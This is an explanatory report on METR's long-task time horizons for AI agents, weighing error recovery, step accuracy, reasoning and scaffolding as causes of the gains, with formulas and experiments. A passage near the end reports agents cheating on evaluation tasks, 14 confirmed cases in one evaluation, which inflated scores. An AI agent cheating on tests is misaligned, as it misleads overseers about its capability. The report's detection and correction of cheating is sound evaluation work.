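# Do AI agents' gains on long tasks come from reliability and error recovery, or from better reasoning?

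## What long-task performance measures, and the abilities it may reflect

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the result, and chooses again. In early 2023, the best agents succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes. By the spring of 2026, they succeeded as often on tasks that take a person more than a working day. These figures come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measurements, attributed the growth it measured to improvements in reliability, adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. How much each contributed is an open question.

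The answer matters because each explanation leads to different predictions about what agents will be able to do. If agents have mainly become less prone to slips, they should go on to master long but routine tasks, while tasks that require one very hard idea may stay out of reach, however short they are. If agents have mainly become better at reasoning, they should become able to do those harder tasks too. If the gain comes from repairing mistakes, agents should do best where mistakes show up quickly, such as through a failed test, and much worse where nothing reveals them. If much of the gain comes from the software around the model, older models should improve when engineers give them newer software. The answer also affects how to fix an agent that keeps failing. A company could add automatic checks, pay for a stronger model or rebuild the tooling, and the wrong choice wastes money. The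 answer matters for safety as well, because many AI developers have committed to using measures of capability to decide what safeguards a model needs.

### One run, step by step

Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold. It gives the model its prompt and tools, returns the result of each action, and controls what stays in the model's limited memory. A run is an agent's single attempt at a task, and the transcript is the written record of that run.

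One task in METR's collection, which takes a skilled person 56 minutes, is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. Suppose an agent attempts something similar. It correctly infers the rules, including that dates put the day before the month, but the script it writes reads the month first. When the agent runs the script on the examples, it stops at a record dated 17/04 because there is no seventeenth month. The scaffold returns the error message. The agent swaps the two fields, runs the script again, finds that every output matches the examples, and submits its work.

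The agent was a little lucky to get an error message. If the files had contained only dates like 03/04, the script would have finished without one and turned April into March. The agent could still have caught the mistake by comparing its output with the examples, but only if it had thought to do so. A successful run is scored as a pass, and the score doesn't show the mistake or the repair.

### The time horizon

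METR uses such passes and failures to calculate an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length means the time a skilled human takes. To measure it, METR times contracted professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. It then takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. Researchers estimate the length of tasks that lack usable human times. The original suite of 170 tasks ranged from one-second questions to 30-hour projects.

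Agents then attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs for each pairing of agent and task; METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries its current values, describes six, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. METR scores every run as a success or a failure and fits this curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

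Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR explained in a March 2026 post on its modelling choices that it fits *h* and β separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

If an agent has a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes and β is set to 1 for easy arithmetic, its chance of success on a four-hour task is σ(log 60 − log 240) = σ(−1.39) = 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, using natural logarithms. The same formula gives 80% for a 15-minute task, so the agent's 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. A steeper curve, with β at 2, would keep the 50% horizon at 60 minutes but change the chances to about 6% on the four-hour task and 94% on the 15-minute task.

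The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, based on how long the task takes people. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours, since agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers what came before can understand.

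However, a task may take a person eight hours either because it has many ordinary steps or because it contains a problem that takes hours to solve. One of METR's eight-hour tasks, which presumably involves both, is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors. An agent could therefore score higher on a scale based on human time either by no longer making mistakes on ordinary steps or by solving harder problems, and an explanation of the gains has to separate the two.

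Tasks do not get harder for an AI at an even rate as the time they take humans increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming an even rate. He found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth in horizons may have needed less improvement in the models than its size suggests.

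### The trend as it stands

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its estimates, based on 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from that release, and the last two were added later.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
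| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The January values for recent models are somewhat too high. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake that it estimated had inflated them by up to 20% of the old figure. When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

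Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. In the January release, the doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growth looks faster in the later years partly because of the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which steepens the line between them.

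The longest horizons, in the bottom rows of the table, deserve less trust than the direction of the trend. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, said she did not take the twelve-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. If METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, that figure drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. When METR instead counted all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimated horizon also fell, from twelve hours to nine, because the fitted curve became steeper. The doubling time is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed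 by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

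Performance has also risen on work outside the benchmark, from a lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 gives the company's own estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a human two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success rates differed widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

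In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that the benchmark badly overstates what agents can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on work that takes people at OpenAI about 16 minutes, while a benchmark-based estimate is 33 times as long. That estimate is an extrapolation from a general index of model ability, not a horizon METR measured. The two figures also rest on different measures of human time. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. An hour on METR's scale may therefore be only a few minutes for an insider. This difference could explain much of Naam's gap, though probably not all of it, and the messiness of real work could plausibly explain the rest.

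### What could have improved

The date-conversion run is a convenient place to define the candidate causes, since all of them are present in it.

Step accuracy is the chance that the agent carries out a single step correctly. The agent had the right rule for dates but wrote the wrong code, so the fault lay in execution, which means carrying out a known plan. Error recovery means detecting and fixing one's own mistake within the same run, without outside help. An error message from a program the agent chose to run does not count as outside help, but a hint from a person would.

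Reasoning is working out what to do or what follows, including choosing a plan. The agent reasoned when it inferred the conversion rules from examples and when it traced the crash to the order of day and month. Tool use is picking a suitable tool, calling it correctly and using its output. An example is the agent running its script instead of just rereading the code and declaring it finished. The scaffold let the agent run code, returned the error message and allowed another attempt.

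If any one of these were missing, the run would probably fail. Without the repair, the script would still crash. Without the inference about dates, the agent wouldn't know the correct fix, and a scaffold that allowed only one attempt would give it no chance to apply one. An analyst could therefore reasonably credit the whole success to recovery, reasoning, tool use or the scaffold, but adding up those credits would count the same success several times. A more accurate agent would have written the date line correctly the first time and received the same score without needing to recover.

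A time horizon measures a model and its scaffold together. Comparing models across years does not remove this difficulty, because the scaffold has also changed. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, an outside guide to the data, notes that METR ran most models with one scaffold of its own but modified it slightly for o1 and o1-preview. METR now chooses each model's scaffold from several, including the coding products Claude Code and Codex, after trials on a small set of practice tasks.

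### Three meanings of "reliability"

Much of the disagreement about causes depends on what "reliability" means, and writers use the word in three senses. One is step accuracy. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post announcing the original results, expresses a similar idea when it says that agents seem to struggle with stringing actions together more than they lack the skill for single steps.

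Reliability can also mean consistency, or getting the same outcome when the same task is run again. A 50% success rate doesn't measure this. One agent might always pass half the tasks and always fail the rest, while another might pass every task on half its attempts. Both would score 50%, but only the first is consistent. Real agents fall in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

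In the third sense, "reliability" means a high success rate, as when METR discusses horizons "at a higher reliability level" such as 99%. An agent could be reliable in this sense while constantly making mistakes, as long as it fixed nearly all of them before the run ended. Kwa and colleagues write of "greater reliability and self-awareness in task execution", which fits step accuracy best, but "50% reliability" in the same paper clearly means a success rate.

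## METR's explanation of the gains and the 63 transcripts behind it

METR attributes the growth in time horizons to four causes, but it had no measurement that could rank them and relied mainly on people reading transcripts. In the March 2025 abstract, METR named "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes" as the apparent main drivers of the growth, and then added improved tool use and logical reasoning. Most readers would take that as ranking reasoning below reliability. However, the introduction in March listed reasoning and tool use first and reliability last, and the third version of the paper names the same four causes without ranking them. Since the ranking was never measured, the new wording probably doesn't mean that METR withdrew a finding.

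### How METR read the transcripts

METR found five groups of tasks on which older models such as GPT-4 did much worse than the models of early 2025. Three covered specialist subjects: training machine-learning models, working out what a compiled program does without its source code, and cybersecurity contests. The fourth required the agent to take its own limitations into account, and the fifth required it to defeat an opposing strategy. Contractors read every run by every model on these tasks and noted possible reasons for the improvement. From this, METR concluded that newer models used tools better, were less likely to repeat actions that had already failed, and did better on the parts of tasks that required logic or code.

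Reading transcripts helps find explanations but is poorly suited to measuring how much each one matters. METR chose the tasks because newer models did better on them, so the findings may not hold for the rest of the suite. In the three specialist subjects, a model could also improve by knowing more, which METR does not list as an explanation.

### The 63 failed runs

METR also sampled 63 failed runs and labelled each by hand with a single cause of failure. Of these, 31 were by GPT-4 1106, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and 32 were by o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024 that writes long intermediate text, known as thinking, before it answers or acts.

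"Repeating failed actions" means the agent kept doing something that made no progress, such as rerunning a command that returned an error, without trying anything else. "Premature task abandonment" means it stopped partway and submitted either a nonsensical answer or a solution it had not checked, often before looking at all the files it needed. "Incorrect mental math or reasoning" means an arithmetic or logical error at a crucial step made the run fail. "Poor planning or tool choice" means the agent's plan could not have worked or its tools were unsuitable.

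| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Premature task abandonment | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect mental math or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or tool choice | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

METR regards the fall in repetition as quantitative evidence that models have become better at adapting to mistakes. If both models were equally prone to repetition, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time (one-sided Fisher's exact test). Multiplying by five, because a gap could have appeared in any of the table's five rows, raises this to about 1%. The rise in abandonment is weaker evidence, with a corresponding probability of about 4% before correction. METR suggests that the rise may reflect harder tasks or a quirk of o1.

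### What the fall in repetition could explain

The table gives each cause as a share of failures, but o1 also failed less often, so the number of failures per 100 attempts is a fairer comparison. HCAST, the largest part of METR's suite, is a set of software tasks that take people between one minute and about 30 hours. GPT-4 1106 failed 70% of the time on HCAST, and o1 failed 46%. The figures that follow multiply METR's shares by those failure rates. METR did not do this calculation, which assumes that the sampled runs are typical of each model's failures on HCAST.

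On that assumption, repeated actions caused about 27 failures per 100 attempts by GPT-4 1106 and about 3 per 100 by o1. That drop of 24 equals the drop in total failures, from 70 to 46. Reasoning errors fell only from about 14 to 10, and planning failures stayed at about 9. If these numbers are right, agents improved because they stopped getting stuck repeating actions. But the samples are small, and the 95% ranges for repeated-action failures are wide, roughly 16 to 40 for GPT-4 1106 and 1 to 10 for o1.

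METR's tasks also suit an agent that keeps trying new things. Very few punish a single mistake, and most environments don't change until the agent acts. The main exception METR names is submitting an answer too early, which the agent cannot undo. METR also found that most models' success rates stopped rising well before the models reached the limit on how much text they could process. Agents stuck in loops would produce this pattern, because they would spend any extra turns repeating themselves, but so would agents that lacked the right idea.

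### Why the same counts allow other explanations

An agent that escapes a loop may still make a reasoning error or give up, and METR would then count the run under that cause instead. The match between the two drops of 24 could therefore be a coincidence. The invented example below starts and ends with the same numbers of failures per 100 attempts, but better recovery produces only half of the gain.

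| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 | Effect of escaping loops | Effect of other improvements | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 27 | −24 | 0 | 3 |
| Premature task abandonment | 18 | +5 | 0 | 23 |
| Incorrect mental math or reasoning | 14 | +5 | −9 | 10 |
| Poor planning or tool choice | 9 | +2 | −2 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 70 | −12 | −12 | 46 |

In this scenario, 24 runs escape their loops, but 12 of them fail later for another reason. Better reasoning and planning, along with a small change in the "other" row, prevent another 12 failures. METR's counts fit this scenario and the one in which recovery explains the whole gain equally well.

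METR could have narrowed the possible explanations by reading the runs in which o1 succeeded at tasks that GPT-4 1106 had failed. In some of those runs, the agent may have made a mistake and fixed it, while in others it may have done everything correctly the first time. METR's count covers only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how common each kind of success was.

Another problem is that each run gets only one label, even though it can fail for two reasons at once. An agent may keep rerunning a broken command because it does not understand the error message. Under METR's definitions, that run would probably count as repetition, even though better reasoning would have prevented the failure. In the date-conversion example, an agent that did not notice that the day and month were swapped might have run the same script until it reached its limit.

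One of METR's side experiments shows how hard it can be to classify an agent's failure. METR asked agents a question about the "AR report", which they had to find in nested folders. o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed the answer. One could classify such a failure as poor planning, premature abandonment or failure to recover from an unsuccessful search. o1 succeeded in 34% of runs on this version. METR then made the task messier by giving the files meaningless names and leaving the report's name out of the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1 searched more broadly and succeeded in 50% of runs. There were only about a hundred runs across both versions, so some of the improvement may be luck.

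The table also has no row for reliability, the first cause listed in the March abstract. If reliability means step accuracy, it would show up as fewer slips in carrying out a sound plan, but METR did not count those slips separately. Its nearest measure of step accuracy is a set of 66 single-step questions, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. GPT-4 1106 answered 97% of these correctly and o1 answered 100%, after rounding. That gap could matter a great deal over hundreds of steps, or hardly at all if agents mostly fail on the hardest step.

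Premature abandonment also complicates the evidence on recovery, because an agent that submits unchecked work has skipped the first half of error recovery, noticing the mistake. Repetition and abandonment together account for 20 of GPT-4 1106's 31 failures and 18 of o1's 32. Per 100 HCAST attempts, these failures fell from about 45 to 26, which is still most of the gain. As a share of all failures, they fell only from 65% to 56%. o1 got stuck much less often than GPT-4 1106, but it doesn't seem to have become better at checking its work before submitting.

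METR points out that the tasks o1 failed were harder, because it passed more of the easier ones. A model whose reasoning had not improved would probably make more reasoning errors on harder tasks, but o1 made slightly fewer per 100 attempts. Its reasoning may therefore have improved by more than the drop from 14 to 10 suggests. The same could be true of recovery, because there are presumably more ways to get stuck on a harder task.

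The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on recovery alone. METR dates the improvement in recovery from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. But GPT-4o succeeded on HCAST 30% of the time, the same as GPT-4 1106, and both had time horizons of about nine minutes. GPT-4o did beat GPT-4 Turbo, which succeeded 23% of the time, so the timing fits better if the comparison starts from that model. Perhaps recovery helps only in combination with other abilities, since an agent that stops repeating a bad command still needs a better idea to try next.

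### The two models ran in different scaffolds

METR's basic scaffold let models run Python and command-line instructions. METR used a different scaffold for o1 and o1-preview because they seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback from the environment and acting as agents in general. METR credits nearly the same abilities for the gains. It also put two to three engineer-weeks each into improving the performance of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the other models.

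o1's scaffold was called triframe. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes how it works. Before each action, an advisor suggests a strategy. Several actors then propose possible actions, several raters compare them, and the scaffold carries out only the one with the highest rating. The advisor, actors and raters are all language-model agents working inside the scaffold. In the 2025 study, triframe generated six candidate actions at a time for o1.

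This design could reduce repetition even if the model itself had not improved. Suppose a model stuck on an error proposes the same failed command 70% of the time. A simple loop would run the command each time. If triframe collected six independent proposals and the raters always chose a different command when there was one, the agent would repeat the failed command only when all six proposals were the same, or about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). The real effect is probably smaller, because six proposals from one model tend to be similar and raters make mistakes. Still, some of the fall from 12 repetition failures to 2 may be due to the scaffold, and METR's counts are not enough to estimate how much.

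The scaffold is unlikely to explain all of the progress. METR's transcript example of better recovery compares GPT-4 Turbo with the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both used the same scaffold. Success on HCAST doubled between the two, from 23% to 46%. But one example can't show how often the newer model recovered or how much of the doubling came from recovery. Answering those questions requires measuring recovery directly, as researchers later did.

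METR could have separated the effects of the model and the scaffold by running GPT-4 1106 in triframe and o1 in the basic scaffold, then labelling the failures of all four combinations. If GPT-4 1106 had stopped repeating itself in triframe, the scaffold would account for much of the improvement.

### Messy tasks and missing feedback

The transcripts also showed that agents in early 2025 still struggled with tasks that METR calls messy, especially those that gave no clear feedback or required agents to seek out information on their own. To test this impression, METR checked its longer tasks for 16 properties, such as having no easy way to check an answer, allowing irreversible mistakes, and taking place in an environment that changes by itself. Two contractors and a researcher labeled the tasks, and each task's messiness score was the number of properties it had.

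The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so even its messiest tasks were less messy than that. On HCAST, each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8% lower than METR would expect from the task's length. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not explain.

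Agents nevertheless improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. If agents had improved mainly by reacting to error messages and failed tests, we would expect smaller gains where feedback was poor. The equal gains are only weak evidence against that explanation, because the messiness score combines feedback with many unrelated properties, such as whether the task is unusual or involves an opponent. METR also chose the properties partly because it expected them to be hard for current models, which may exaggerate how much messiness matters.

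A count of failures would miss some weaknesses, because code that has them can still pass automatic tests. In a later study of 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, METR found that early-2025 agents often wrote code that worked but could not easily be used as it was, because of problems such as poor test coverage, formatting and general code quality.

### Later models

The 63 transcripts cover only an early part of the growth in time horizons. METR originally estimated a horizon of about 9 minutes for GPT-4 1106 and 39 minutes for o1, a little over two doublings. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours or more is at least another four and a half doublings, although the comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks. The causes of the growth may have changed over that time. For example, once agents rarely get stuck in loops, reducing loops further can improve their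 results only slightly.

METR does not appear to have repeated the count on later models. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it reviewed many failed runs by hand, as it had for GPT-5, to look for faults in the tasks. Some failures were genuine, but others came from tasks that had ambiguous instructions or required abilities the scaffold did not provide. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, and raised GPT-5's by about the same proportion. METR's report does not break down the genuine failures by cause. The 2025 count had no separate category for faulty tasks, so any failures they caused among the 63 runs would have been classed as "other" or counted against the agent.

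A new count would also benefit from a much larger sample. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an analysis of 6,390 transcripts for tool-use faults and other model failures. That is about a hundred times as many transcripts as METR labelled.

Cheating would need its own category, because an agent that cheats may have made no slip and no reasoning error, so none of the four causes in METR's original table would describe the failure. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR used GPT-5 to screen 385 runs and then confirmed by hand that the agent had cheated in 14 of them. Counting those runs as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The effect has since grown. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* covers a June 2026 evaluation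 whose result depended on how METR scored cheating.

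## The case that agents fail in carrying out plans, not in reasoning

A run can fail because the plan was bad or because a good plan was carried out badly, and METR's transcripts contain both kinds of failure. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the second kind by giving models a complete plan and all the knowledge they needed. The models still failed once the task became long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that models fail at longer versions of simple tasks because of errors in execution, not an inability to reason.

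Sinha and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight. Planning means deciding to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose. Execution means doing all of that correctly for every flight. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, took the failure of thinking models on longer tasks as a sign that their reasoning is illusory. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many steps before going wrong.

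### How step accuracy turns into task length

Suppose a task has *H* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of success is *p* multiplied by itself *H* times. Setting that equal to a chosen success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the length of task the model completes at that rate:

$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

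With *s* at 0.5, the formula gives these lengths:

| Step accuracy | Steps completed at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
| 99.5% | about 138 |
| 99.9% | about 693 |

Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate doubles the length of the tasks a model can finish. The illusion in the paper's title is that progress looks small when measured on single steps. A single-step test would show almost no improvement as accuracy rose from 99% to 99.9%, even though the model could finish tasks ten times longer.

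METR measures time horizons in human working time rather than steps, but a rough conversion shows how the argument would apply to them. If each minute of human work were one step, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes would correspond to a step accuracy of 82%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to 98.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6's twelve hours to 99.9%. On this account, a gain of about one percentage point in step accuracy produced the increase from one hour to twelve.

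The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and their own experiments contradict the first two. The steps in real tasks also vary in difficulty, which a single value of *p* cannot represent.

Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, had already used the same equation to reach a pessimistic conclusion. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slide, which gives the chance that an answer of length *n* is correct as (1 − *e*)ⁿ, "assuming independence of errors". Here *e* is the chance that any one token (a word or piece of a word) takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. LeCun emphasized that the chance of success shrinks exponentially as answers get longer, whereas Sinha and colleagues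 emphasize how much longer tasks can get as *e* falls. The equation fits both views because it doesn't determine how small *e* can become. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in systems that check their work.

### Adding recovery to the formula

An agent that can repair its mistakes needs a different formula. The following extension is not in the paper by Sinha and colleagues. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability *e*, and the agent repairs the mistake with probability *r* before it does lasting damage. Each step then causes lasting damage with probability *e*(1 − *r*), and the 50% horizon is:

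$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln\big(1-e(1-r)\big)} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{e(1-r)}$$

An agent that gets 2% of its steps wrong and repairs half of those mistakes has a horizon of about 69 steps. It could double this by making half as many mistakes, or by repairing three-quarters of the mistakes it makes now.

| Agent | Mistakes per 100 steps | Share repaired | Unrepaired mistakes per 100 steps | 50% horizon |
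|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 50% | 1 | 69 steps |
| Fewer mistakes | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 138 steps |
| More repairs | 2 | 75% | 0.5 | 138 steps |

Neither the horizon nor the success rate at any other task length can distinguish the two improvements, because under these assumptions success depends only on the number of unrepaired mistakes. An analyst would have to count mistakes and repairs inside the runs. Even those counts wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, which can help an agent both avoid mistakes and work out how to fix them.

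The extension also assumes that the agent either repairs a mistake at once or never. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a more detailed model in which a mistake lingers until the agent repairs it or fails because of it. In their example, each step has a 3% chance of introducing a mistake. While a mistake lingers, each step has a 25% chance of repairing it and a 5% chance of turning it into a failure, so the agent repairs about 83% of its mistakes in time. With these values, the simple formula gives a 61% chance of surviving 100 steps, and their model gives about 60%. If the agent never repairs a mistake, their model gives about 10%.

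### The running-sum experiment

To measure execution on its own, Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning. They gave the model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common English words. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), in that order, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7. The words serve as the plan because they specify what to look up and in what order.

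They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, running each on 100 sequences. The models had to answer directly, without any thinking. Task accuracy was the share of sequences in which a model had made no mistake so far.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have lasted 69 turns, while lasting 15 turns corresponds to an average step accuracy of about 95.5%. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones in the same family, even though the smaller ones could already do each step. Extra knowledge can't explain that difference, because the prompt included the dictionary.

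Models were almost perfect over long sequences when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add a supplied number to their own running total, and much faster when they also had to look up the number. The difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

### Self-conditioning

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the sequence went on, which the simple formula does not account for. One possible cause is the growing amount of text the model has to process. Another is self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones.

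Sinha and colleagues distinguished these causes by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, choosing what share of those were wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Since the researchers controlled that share and kept the length the same, this is good evidence that the mistakes caused the additional decline.

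Increasing model size removed only the effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as mistakes accumulated. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this self-conditioning comes from the way language models are trained. A model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a record full of mistakes, that may be another mistake.

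Asking the model to check its previous total before each turn did not reliably fix the problem. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checking used up their context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and their accuracy then collapsed. Removing older turns from the history worked better. However, the running sum is unusually well suited to this method because a model needs only the last total to continue, while an agent debugging a program may need information from two hours earlier.

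Self-conditioning is different from carrying an old mistake forward. Step accuracy in the running-sum experiment measures whether the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A model that is off by ten but adds every later number correctly has made one mistake, although all its later totals are wrong.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested whether a model would fix an old mistake of this kind. He had Qwen3-8B number each record in a long list, with thinking turned off. Around step 100, he changed the number in the model's answer to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before each later record, the model returned to it within two steps in every run. The runs without reminders show a complete lack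 of error recovery but no self-conditioning, since the model still added one correctly each time.

Serval also found that the model recognized repeated records less accurately late in a run, even when it had made no earlier mistakes. This result rests on only five late errors on each of two machines, but it fits the finding that length alone does some harm. He tested a simpler counter instead of repeating the running-sum test, and the model made no errors in 8,000 steps unless he inserted extra text before the records. A model can therefore keep a simple count accurate for a long time.

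### Thinking removes self-conditioning

When Sinha and colleagues turned thinking on, the Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This is possibly because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, makes it less likely to continue patterns in its context. The software also removed earlier thinking from the history, which may have helped the model treat each turn independently. Prompting Gemma3 models to work step by step did not stop self-conditioning, although in that test the written-out steps stayed in the history.

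Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. To measure this, the researchers supplied many words at once and asked only for the final total. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, managed over 100. R1 had also received extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking. However, prompting the non-thinking models to write out their steps also improved their results considerably.

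Among the leading thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 gave the right total at least 80% of the time on lists of up to 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple formula, the results for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95%. GPT-5 received all the words in one message and never had to respond to new results, so its score does not show that it could take 2,176 actions as an agent.

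The success of thinking is a problem for the execution view. If a model has to think in order to execute, execution seems less separate from reasoning than Sinha and colleagues suggest, and it may have improved because reasoning did.

The best reply is that a model can write out its thinking without doing much reasoning. The running sum involves no choice of plan, so the model probably uses its thinking to record each number as it goes, much as a person adding a long column of figures makes fewer mistakes on paper without being any better at mathematics.

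An experiment with a longer calculation supports the comparison with scratch paper. Pai and Xian (*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, 2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code. The model had to make 196 tool calls in order and carry four exact numbers from one call to the next. It gave the right answer in 21 of the 34 runs it completed with one provider. Another 71 runs ended without an answer, though some of those were development runs that the researchers had stopped. The overall success rate is therefore between 20% and 62%. To succeed that often, the model would have to get each step right about 99.2% to 99.8% of the time.

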